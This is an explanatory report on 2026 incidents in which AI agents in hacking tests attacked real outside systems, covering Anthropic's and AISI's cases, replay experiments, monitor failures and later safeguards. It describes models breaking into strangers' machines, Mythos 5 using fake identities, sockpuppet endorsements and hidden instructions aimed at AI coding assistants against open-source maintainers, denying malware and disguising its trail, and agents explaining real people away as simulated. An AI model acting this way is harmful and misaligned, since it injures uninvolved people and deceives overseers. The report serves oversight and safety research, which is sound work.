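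A stopping rate of 5.5% over ten actions doesn't show how many runs would eventually stop. If each stretch of ten actions gave the model a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions, which still leaves time for a lot of damage. But if a model that explains away the evidence once will keep doing so, most runs might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

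The original run therefore shows that the model could stop unprompted, which Opus 4.7 did not do in any of its four runs. But it is very weak evidence of how often the model would stop, because one success in one attempt rules out only rates below 5% by the usual 95% standard. Three models in three different exercises also cannot establish that newer models behave better. Anthropic warned in July that the cases were not a controlled comparison, but it still presented the pattern as consistent with improvement.

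In September, Anthropic made a better comparison by putting nine models at the same two points in the research model's run. At the first point, the research model was about to attack its target's neighbours, and at the second it had backed off. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

| Model | Held back from attacking the neighbours on the next turn | Backed off within ten turns after reaching the real company |
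|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | about 85% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 85% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | near 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | about 25% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | about 38% | under 1% |
| Sonnet 5 | about 25% | 0% |
| Research model | near 0% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | near 0% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 75% | about 14% |

Newer models did not do steadily better than older ones. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that did fairly well at both points, and even it usually failed to back off from the real company. Two of the oldest models were the most likely to leave the neighbours alone, while Opus 5, one of the newest, almost always went ahead. Opus 5 had done much better than older models in Anthropic's replays of the other two July cases and in its simulated sandbox tests, so a model's behaviour depends heavily on the situation.

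Opus 4.6 scored well in the single-turn replays even though an early version of it was responsible for the January break-in, which suggests that these replays measure little.

### The model that tried to give up

In January 2026, Anthropic was testing a checkpoint of Opus 4.6, a copy saved partway through training. The model accidentally gave its target machine a network address that clashed with another machine's. This cut off the target and made the exercise impossible.

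The model identified what had happened and tried to end the task with the command provided for that. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to stop seven more times during the run.

Between these attempts it kept looking for the flag. After failing to reach the target by permitted means, it found the way onto the internet that the research model would later use. It got into an outside party's machine, gained administrator access and collected more credentials. It also read one person's personal information and changed the machine's settings to make access easier. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget.

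The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the four cases amount to a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner built all the exercises. The shared partner explains the open connection, but not the broken exit, which was Anthropic's fault, or the model's decision to attack strangers once it could not leave. With nothing useful left to do, the model could have used up its budget harmlessly.

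The model never described its surroundings as simulated. In 87% of its recorded reasoning steps, it assumed the outside machines were part of the exercise, and it never asked whether it was allowed to attack them. In three places, all close together, it considered that they might belong to someone else. At action 904 it wrote that they were probably not part of its challenge. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it always said it was authorised, and it never named an uninvolved outsider as the most likely owner.

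Anthropic is less worried about this case than about the other three, largely because the model tried to stop. That is reasonable as a judgement of the model's intent, but the attempt to stop did not help the victim, and the model showed at least as little regard for ownership as Opus 4.7 did. Anthropic has studied the case only briefly, without the resampling it used on the others, and says it has since changed its training considerably.

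### From 141,006 transcripts to 481 million

The July search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic blames the volume of records and its wish to publish quickly. The mistake was apparently in choosing which records to read, not in misreading them. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR's outside investigation, which had not yet formally begun.

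Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with training tasks, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and logs of agents that other agents had started. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found the four known cases again and no others of "similar or worse severity".

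This makes it unlikely that Anthropic's test records contain many more break-ins as obvious as these four, but it is weaker evidence that there are none. Anthropic has not published an error rate for either stage, and finding four cases that the company already knew about is an easy test. Even if the four had been a representative sample, a search that misses half of all cases would find all four about one time in sixteen.

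Cases in which the model did not write about the harm are the most likely to have gone undetected. Anthropic tested its existing monitors on the research model's run. The Claude Code monitor would have blocked only 7% of the model's actions, possibly because the run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. The offline monitor would have flagged the run, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. If the model had never realised that the company was real, someone reading the transcript might not have realised it either. The September search used a different process, but it also depended on what the transcripts contained.

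The wording of the result does not rule out milder incidents, and Anthropic has not said how many it found. The search also did not find the case at AISI, which suggests it did not cover runs that outside testers carry out on their own systems.

It is unclear how much of Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude the search covered. US Representative Casar (2026) had asked the company how often in the past year a model deployed internally had acted outside its authorised container. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, Casar complained that Anthropic had not answered the question or released the logs. A week later Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and the results of the wider search, but neither includes the number Casar asked for.

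### METR's investigation

Anthropic was already discussing an outside review with METR in July, and announced their agreement on 9 September. The investigation covers all four cases. METR also has access to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The two organisations can agree to extend the initial eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

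These terms are much more generous than those for the OpenAI investigation, in which Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and could not examine training. They also come close to what METR had asked for in July. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff and run the models themselves to try to reproduce the behaviour. METR also wanted them to examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. Anthropic's July plan included access to the models, but its September summary of the agreement mentions only transcripts and staff.

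Infosecurity Magazine points out that the announcement came a day after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Mythos 5.1 has the best results in the table above, and those results come from Anthropic. METR could check them if it can run the models.

If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its list of updates from late November has no report on the Anthropic break-ins, and in early December its homepage featured its work on the Hugging Face attack but nothing equivalent for Anthropic.

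METR's other publications on Anthropic since September are easy to confuse with the investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a broader arrangement that gives a METR team employee-like access and lets METR publish the results of its risk assessments.

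Access on this scale doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. It has not said what it may redact from the report on the break-ins, which would probably need to draw on details of the models' training to explain why they behaved as they did.

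## The British government test reported on the day of the meeting

AISI discovered its own case on 28 July, the day after Anthropic began contacting the organisations that Claude had broken into, and published its report on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 again caused most of the problems, but this time the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access.

### The task and its limits

AISI ran the test itself, on its own research systems and with the developers' filters switched off. According to OpenAI (2026), in a reply published the same day, AISI's prompt told each agent to play a security expert taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise. The agent had to break into three connected practice environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but gave no rules for using the internet. AISI intended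 the agents' permission to end at the edge of the practice networks, but left them to infer this.

AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, which came from two of the seven models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five. The difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance, although the runs were not fully independent, because some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. AISI warns against counting the 19 actions as 19 separate incidents, since most came from one agent pursuing one plan.

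### The attack on an open-source project

That agent ran for about 34 hours. After it failed to reach the flag by permitted means, it searched GitHub for words connected with the exercise and found a public software project. It assumed the project was part of the test, but the project belonged to real people who were not involved in the test.

The agent chose a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses. It submitted a malicious change to the project, presented as a fix for a crash, and opened a second account to pose as another user who approved of the change. According to the timeline Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report, the agent also emailed both project maintainers (the people who decide which changes to accept) under invented names and sent five file transfers. Some of its messages contained hidden instructions meant for AI coding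 assistants.

A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. The agent then used its second account to support the denial, and planned to wait a few minutes before posting so that the post would read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated". It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A maintainer refused the change.

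In the AISI test, Mythos 5 lied to particular people and kept lying after they objected, whereas in the PyPI case it had published a package and left strangers' machines to install it. Liu and Gold, in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, quote AISI as saying it had never before seen unprompted deception this severe against a real person. Anthropic later called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

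AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But the malicious code evidently worked when someone ran it, and only that person's caution kept the agent out of an ordinary computer. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol did

GPT-5.6 Sol took both actions in a single run. In the first, it used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public view to check whether a machine on the practice network was regularly contacting GitHub or a similar service. It also tried to recover an account and get round limits on requests, and it registered accounts with outside network providers.

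In the second, it made a server in its own test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code for a known flaw in software on the practice network. The set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. The server disappeared when the test ended.

These actions were much milder than Mythos 5's. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived nobody and aimed its attack code at a target it was allowed to attack. AISI counted the actions as unauthorised because they involved real accounts and services outside the practice networks, and the task did not require them.

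The borrowed token came from an agent that had left public messages on GitHub, offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these instructions. OpenAI's agents had cooperated in a similar way through an internal software store, which OpenAI could shut down. In AISI's test, the agents cooperated through a public website, and a model from one company used access left by a model from another. Separating the runs inside the test environment could not have prevented this while they all had internet access.

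### Detection and replies

The agent was using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get round restrictions on GitHub. Data leaving through Tor alerted AISI's security team. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious change, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI responded quickly once alerted, but the alert came late. It came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no monitor on the test as it ran. At least one outsider had identified the code as malware while the agent was still there to dispute it. If the agent had not used Tor, AISI might have learned of the attack from GitHub or the maintainers.

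GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. It helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with. AISI says it has contacted the other affected parties.

Neither developer disputed AISI's account. Anthropic told Axios that the case "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about safe testing, and promised its own investigation. OpenAI said that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use, and that it would review how it approves outside tests that involve internet access or lowered safeguards. In its post, OpenAI also disclosed the separate case in which its model attacked the company with the matching name during a test run by Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covers both cases, so it describes the models as sometimes succeeding.

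It is implausible that AISI's case was a stunt to show off the developers' new tools, a suspicion the law firm Pinsent Masons notes among some commentators. A government body with no model to sell found the behaviour, GitHub confirmed part of it, and the report is unflattering about AISI's own test design.

### Whether the report could have informed the White House meeting

People at the meeting on 4 August could have known about AISI's findings, because AISI told OpenAI about the case on 3 August and the company could have raised it. But the findings came too late to shape the framework, which an official had described as complete the day before the meeting. Wider coverage came later. CNA published the Reuters story linking both companies' models to the test, as *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026), at 20:41 Washington time.

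Rankiteo (2026), which collects reports of security incidents, points out that the disclosure coincided with the meeting. There is no public evidence that anyone discussed it there.

### How far the set-up explains the behaviour

In July, Anthropic attributed its own cases to an accidental internet connection and a false prompt. That explanation does not fit AISI's test, in which the agents were deliberately given internet access and were not told they lacked it. Mythos 5 still called the people it was deceiving "personas", much as it had called PyPI part of a simulation.

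The set-up had other faults. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the permitted scope. OpenAI's agents were in a similar situation with their unsolvable tasks. But AISI reports that agents also went beyond the permitted scope in runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the exercise as intended.

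AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. The label fits the lack of a rule about the internet, but AISI had specified which networks the agents could attack. Mythos 5 treated a stranger's GitHub project as a target only after wrongly concluding that it was part of the exercise.

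Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. This is a fair criticism of AISI's planning, but it doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour. AISI gave the agents internet access and turned off the filters in all 122 runs, and the agents stayed within bounds in 112 of them.

AISI's case therefore weakens the view that the earlier break-ins were caused mainly by faulty set-up. A closed network would have protected the maintainers, but it would not have changed Mythos 5's tendency to act as it did. By 31 August, Anthropic attributed both its own cases and AISI's to a combination of poor operational security and the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, described earlier.

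### The two assessments of October

Anthropic's promised assessment of the AISI transcripts appeared on 23 October, alongside a separate one by AISI. The two organisations had shared transcripts and discussed their findings.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took the main run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change and replaced the transcript with a summary. They then made as many as 16 edits to the summary to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another AI simulated the results of its commands so that nothing reached the internet.

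With about four edits, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when left to continue the task, it attacked every time, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 re-runs. A sample that small is consistent with a true attack rate of about 3% to 31%.

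These results are worse than Anthropic's for the PyPI case, where a plain statement that the machine was live stopped the original upload. Timing and placement may explain the difference. Anthropic's statement came early in the run and in the latest output, while AISI's edits were in a long summary of work already under way. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that rules usually come in the prompt, and Mythos 5 might have given more weight to a prohibition there.

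Anthropic's own replays of the AISI run support the same conclusion. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 stopped without prompting in 2% of replays from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% when researchers added evidence that the developers were real.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found Mythos 5 using bad arguments to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. The model inferred that an AI must be running the project because it contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers who use Claude keep such a file. In another case, a model treated routine contact between a machine on the practice network and GitHub as strong evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Every model they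 tested used some of these arguments, Mythos 5 most often.

Mythos 5 was not the only model with a gap between its answers and its actions. Six of the seven models compared, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's. A direct question also draws a model's attention to harm in a way that the task does not. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Models may therefore have often attacked without weighing harm at all, and a monitor looking for such reasoning would have found none in those attacks.

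The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its conduct. All the replays have a similar problem, because the claim that the maintainer is simulated is true in a replay, though it was false in July. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has noticed the simulation. This is sensible because Mythos 5 made the same claim about real people and acted on it.

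AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, which is to carry out an independent review.

### The case for and against giving tested models the internet

AISI makes a good argument that human attackers have the internet. A test without internet access could underestimate a model, and the developer might then release the model with protections that are too weak. A source told Axios that the sandbox in the Irregular cases also had internet access to make the test realistic, although OpenAI and Irregular call that access a mistake.

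The strongest objection is that other people bear the risk. The maintainers on GitHub had not agreed to take part in a test, and the agents approaching them had no filters. The risk was not remote, since Mythos 5 went out of bounds at AISI far more often than models broke into real systems in Irregular's simulations. The tests differed in too many ways for an exact comparison, but combining a hard task with an open connection was clearly dangerous.

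AISI's other reason for allowing open internet access was that agents need to download tools, but testers can supply the tools in advance or allow connections to a short list of sites. OpenAI's agents broke out through a restricted channel of this kind, but they needed a zero-day to do so. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it is hard to see why its hacking tests lacked them.

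*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes a test of an unreleased OpenAI model in which an AI invented every response. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and no real person was exposed to them. Simulation can replace the internet for learning what a model is inclined to do, but it is a poor way to measure whether an attack would work, because an AI makes up the results. Models may also recognise that they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replays because it did so too often for the results to be trusted.

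Some tests may therefore still need a real connection. Anthropic now allows one for its unreleased models only after working with the tester to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI is adding network controls and live monitoring that can block an action, and its staff must now justify internet access each time. Under these conditions AISI keeps most of what it wanted from the internet, since an agent can read public pages and download tools without being able to open accounts or write to strangers.

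## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table covers the cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have described in detail. It omits the attacks by OpenAI's and Meta's models during Irregular's exercises, because much less is public about them.

| | Hugging Face | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 on PyPI | Research model | Early Opus 4.6 | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased OpenAI research model; GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | Unreleased Anthropic model | Part-trained Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 Sol in one run |
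| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
| Internet access | Blocked | Open by mistake | Open by mistake | Open by mistake | Open by mistake | Granted |
| Methods | Several novel ones, plus exposed credentials | Simple | Simple, after a long search for an account | Simple | Simple | Familiar ones, plus fake identities |
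| Agents | About 700, cooperating | One in each of four runs | One | One | One | One per run, some reusing others' accounts |
| Who detected it | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in old records | Anthropic, in old records | Anthropic, in old records | Anthropic, in old records | A member of the public, then AISI |
| Did the model recognise a real target? | Yes | Yes, but it assumed it had permission | It suspected so early on, then called everything simulated | Only after more than 450 actions | It assumed the target was part of the exercise | It called the people simulated |
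| Did it stop unprompted? | Almost never | No | No | Yes | It tried to quit and could not | No |

The AISI test is the case in which it is least clear when the agent understood that its actions were real. AISI's researchers were still unsure in August, Axios reported.

### Filters off, agents stuck, alarms late

The testers had switched off the models' filters in every case, so the cases alone can't show how much difference the filters would have made. The cases all come from hacking tests because those are the runs without filters and the ones that developers have searched most carefully.

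Many of the agents had a task they could not finish. Most of the tasks on the OpenAI agents' message board were ones no OpenAI model has solved. The early Opus 4.6 had cut off its own target, and the research model's target had shut down. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible within the rules.

The PyPI case fits this pattern less well. Opus 4.7 spent 87% of its run on the practice target before it turned to the real company, and the research model spent about a third of its run on the intended machines. Mythos 5 had settled on publishing a malicious package by action 69 of 1,881, less than 4% of the way through, when it is unlikely to have exhausted the legitimate options. Ensuring that tasks are solvable would remove a common trigger but might not have kept Mythos 5 away from PyPI.

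The first alarm did not come from a monitor on the test itself in any of the cases. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came 11 days after its agents had reached the internet, and it concerned OpenAI's internal systems. AISI noticed unusual traffic about three days into its test. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found its earliest case about seven months after it happened.

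Anthropic had already started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences in April, and had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But it admits that this work did not cover evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For those, it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that configuration was wrong.

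### Breaking out and walking out

OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws both to leave their sandbox and to get into Hugging Face. The Claude models already had internet access, and they got into their targets with leaked or discovered passwords, or through weak protections. OpenAI's case is therefore much stronger evidence of hacking skill. That kind of break-in is also harder to prevent, because checking the network settings would have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's cases but not a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about.

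Anthropic points out that its models had no need to "hack out" of anything. They might still have tried to escape a closed sandbox, since Mythos 5 often tried to escape from Anthropic's simulated ones. More reassuringly, Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, but none had broken through the sandbox or compromised a system outside it.

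The other big difference is cooperation. In its September assessment, Anthropic stresses that each Claude worked alone and never tried to coordinate with other agents or to conceal evidence of its actions. The OpenAI agents did both, but they had far more opportunity to cooperate, because tens of thousands of them shared a software store.

Anthropic's description doesn't apply to AISI's test, which the September assessment left out. In that test, agents reused accounts that earlier agents had set up, and Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

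One of Anthropic's experiments suggests a difference between the companies' models. None of Anthropic's production models attacked in a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, even though the company had deliberately made the attack easy and provided a message board with other agents' notes on how to carry it out. But a few notes are a much weaker influence than hundreds of active agents that reply, hand out tasks and report progress. Anthropic also tested only Claude models, so nobody knows how OpenAI's would have behaved in the same simulation.

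The models also carried on for different reasons, so a single remedy is unlikely to work for all of them. A clear prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays. But OpenAI's agents already knew they were out of bounds, and Mythos 5 usually carried on despite signs that its target was real.

### Whether product safeguards would have stopped the attacks

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that their released products have protections that these tests lacked. The evidence is strongest for the filters that block hacking requests. OpenAI reports that its filters would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. Anthropic ran the filters from three released models, including Claude Fable 5, the generally available counterpart to Mythos 5, on the transcripts of its three July cases.

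All of Anthropic's filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the opening instructions described an attack. They also flagged many of the model's actions when given only the actions, and a single flag is enough to end a session. An ordinary customer would therefore have found it very hard to run the same exercises.

This is weaker evidence about an agent that begins with a harmless task, as OpenAI's spreadsheet agent did in May. The filters would have no harmful opening instruction to detect. They would probably react once the agent started hacking, but might not react to preparatory steps such as opening an email account.

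After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with a released product's standard instructions and software, compared with the shorter, generic instructions it uses to evaluate research models.

This figure warrants some caution. OpenAI's report attributes it to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex, the company's programming tool, in another, where it also calls the experiments preliminary. The report says the rate "can drop" by this much but does not give the number of runs or the rates before and after. It also does not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. That distinction matters because the ExploitGym agents already had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many ignored them.

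Even a reliable 100-fold reduction would not guarantee safety in a test this large. It would have cut the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face to about seven. Seven could still have done serious damage, since one agent obtained the first production credentials for all the others. But they would have had much less help and might never have organised an attack on that scale.

Both companies also offer a second AI that reviews a coding agent's actions before they happen. OpenAI's auto-review examines actions that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run that OpenAI tested. Anthropic's equivalent in Claude Code would probably have stopped the attacks by Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but it missed most of the research model's actions.

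These reviewers depend partly on the user. After Anthropic's blocks three actions in a row, the user decides what to do, and OpenAI's can block a risky action or require the user's confirmation. Someone at the computer would probably notice that something was wrong, but that is less certain in a run that lasts 34 hours. A tired or impatient user might also approve an action just to keep the agent going.

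Anthropic's offline monitor would have missed the worst of the company's cases because it treated Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real as true, but it would have flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack. Even when the monitor works, it can only shorten the delay before someone finds out about a break-in.

The defence also leaves out some people who already use these models. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 without the filters built into Fable 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Outside organisations therefore have the Claude model with the worst record in these cases, without the protection that did best in Anthropic's tests. On 31 August Anthropic was still preparing safety rules for these partners. Product filters also do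 not contain an unreleased model that a developer runs without them, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

Filters can also fail without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed an 11-month gap in a classifier meant to prevent chemical and biological misuse. Filters against hacking may be more reliable, but the episode is a reason to test safeguards continuously.

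### The limits of companies testing themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic tested their safeguards on attacks they already knew about. Neither set of results includes the false alarm rate in ordinary use, which matters because people learn to ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms. OpenAI's staff had already let a run continue after an alert in June.

Anthropic also relied heavily on AI graders to classify what its models wrote and did, and could not check all of the graders' decisions by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, which is reasonable because a grader that is slightly too strict will be too strict in every condition. Anthropic also published its monitor's failure, which makes its more favourable results easier to believe.

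Even honest testing can only find failures that someone thinks to test for. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal that Mythos 5 might behave this badly. The company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a real system with signs of a simulation and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one, and it is adapting its tests to cover runs of thousands of turns and groups of agents.

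Outside checks of both companies' monitoring were less favourable. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports several new weaknesses in the monitoring OpenAI had in place by 21 July, but does not assess later changes.

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report, by Jurkovic and colleagues, is broader. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The reviewers thought "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

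Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders who rely on the published results may be too optimistic about it.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none affected the conclusions. The risk report describes the situation in July, so the review provides little information about the monitors Anthropic introduced in August.

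A low risk of catastrophe also doesn't rule out more break-ins like these, which did limited damage. If the rating is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, the risk will grow as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too.

### What the companies changed

Both companies have strengthened their sandboxes, but to correct different mistakes. At OpenAI, a shared service had become a way out of the sandbox. The company removed the software store from its research environment and began requiring high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which isolate a program from the computer more strictly than ordinary containers do. Two independent sets of network controls surround these machines. High-risk runs may no longer reach the internet, directly or through another service, except for a controlled store of web content that certain tasks need.

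Anthropic's most important change is a simpler requirement that someone check that the sandbox is closed before each cyber evaluation. The company has also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes and is using unreleased models to look for ways out of them. OpenAI is developing similar automated tests. This is a sensible use of the models' skills, since the developer can fix a weakness that an agent finds in a supervised test before it is exploited.

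The two companies' monitoring differs in how quickly it can stop a run. Anthropic's new classifier looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

In July, OpenAI's agents shared Hugging Face's first leaked production credentials on the message board just 26 minutes after getting them, so an hour's delay at that point would have been too long. OpenAI expects its monitors to react much earlier in an attack, and it is building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. Until that works, its system depends more on people than Anthropic's does. However, automatic blocking will ruin legitimate tests if the classifier is too sensitive.

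OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' chains of thought and actions to all work in which a model can use tools. Monitoring actions should help when a model's reasoning is misleading. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on chains of thought in a fraction of its earlier runs. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning, so the mistake is another reason not to rely on a model's written reasoning. Anthropic has added technical measures to prevent it from happening again.

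The changes also affect training. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a version of its classifier designed not to teach models how to evade it. Some of those environments were still closed at the end of August. OpenAI is setting thresholds for when staff must step in during a training run. It also now plans alignment tests for models that it uses only internally, which would have covered the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

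Anthropic has gone further with rules for outside testers. It requires solvable tasks and clear limits in the prompt, and it wants partners to have the model try to escape the sandbox before the real test begins. It wants this trial run under close human supervision, without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. During the real test, a monitor given the permitted scope should alert a person and end any run that goes beyond it.

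These rules would have addressed the main faults in the exercises Irregular built. They apply to unreleased models with reduced safeguards, so partners who already have Mythos 5 must wait for the separate rules. OpenAI's August plan has no comparable section on outside testers, although its models went beyond the permitted limits in tests by both Irregular and AISI. OpenAI had promised on 4 August to review how it approves such tests.

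AISI acknowledged that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", according to The Record. It has tightened its rules on internet access and scanned about 40,000 transcripts of its earlier tests for similar behaviour.

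## The White House framework and the meeting of 4 August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic chose these changes themselves. Meanwhile, the US government was preparing its own tests of advanced models under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order is public, but officials have not published the framework they wrote to carry it out. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

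### What the order requires

Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to build a classified set of hacking tests and design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government a model early.

The tests assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The early access applies to any model capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, sets that threshold. The director consults the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president, as well as the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the agency that protects civilian government systems. The wording does not make clear whether the NSA director also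 rules on each model.

The order doesn't define a covered frontier model any further, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to lawmakers in July. The order's only criterion is hacking ability, and it does not mention a model's size or cost, or whether its weights are open.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the design of the tests and the framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is only consulted, although its testing unit, CAISI, already had experience of this work. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI by May.

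Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then help choose "trusted partners" who also get early access. The partners' access is meant to strengthen critical infrastructure. A power company or a bank, for example, could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before attackers have anything as capable.

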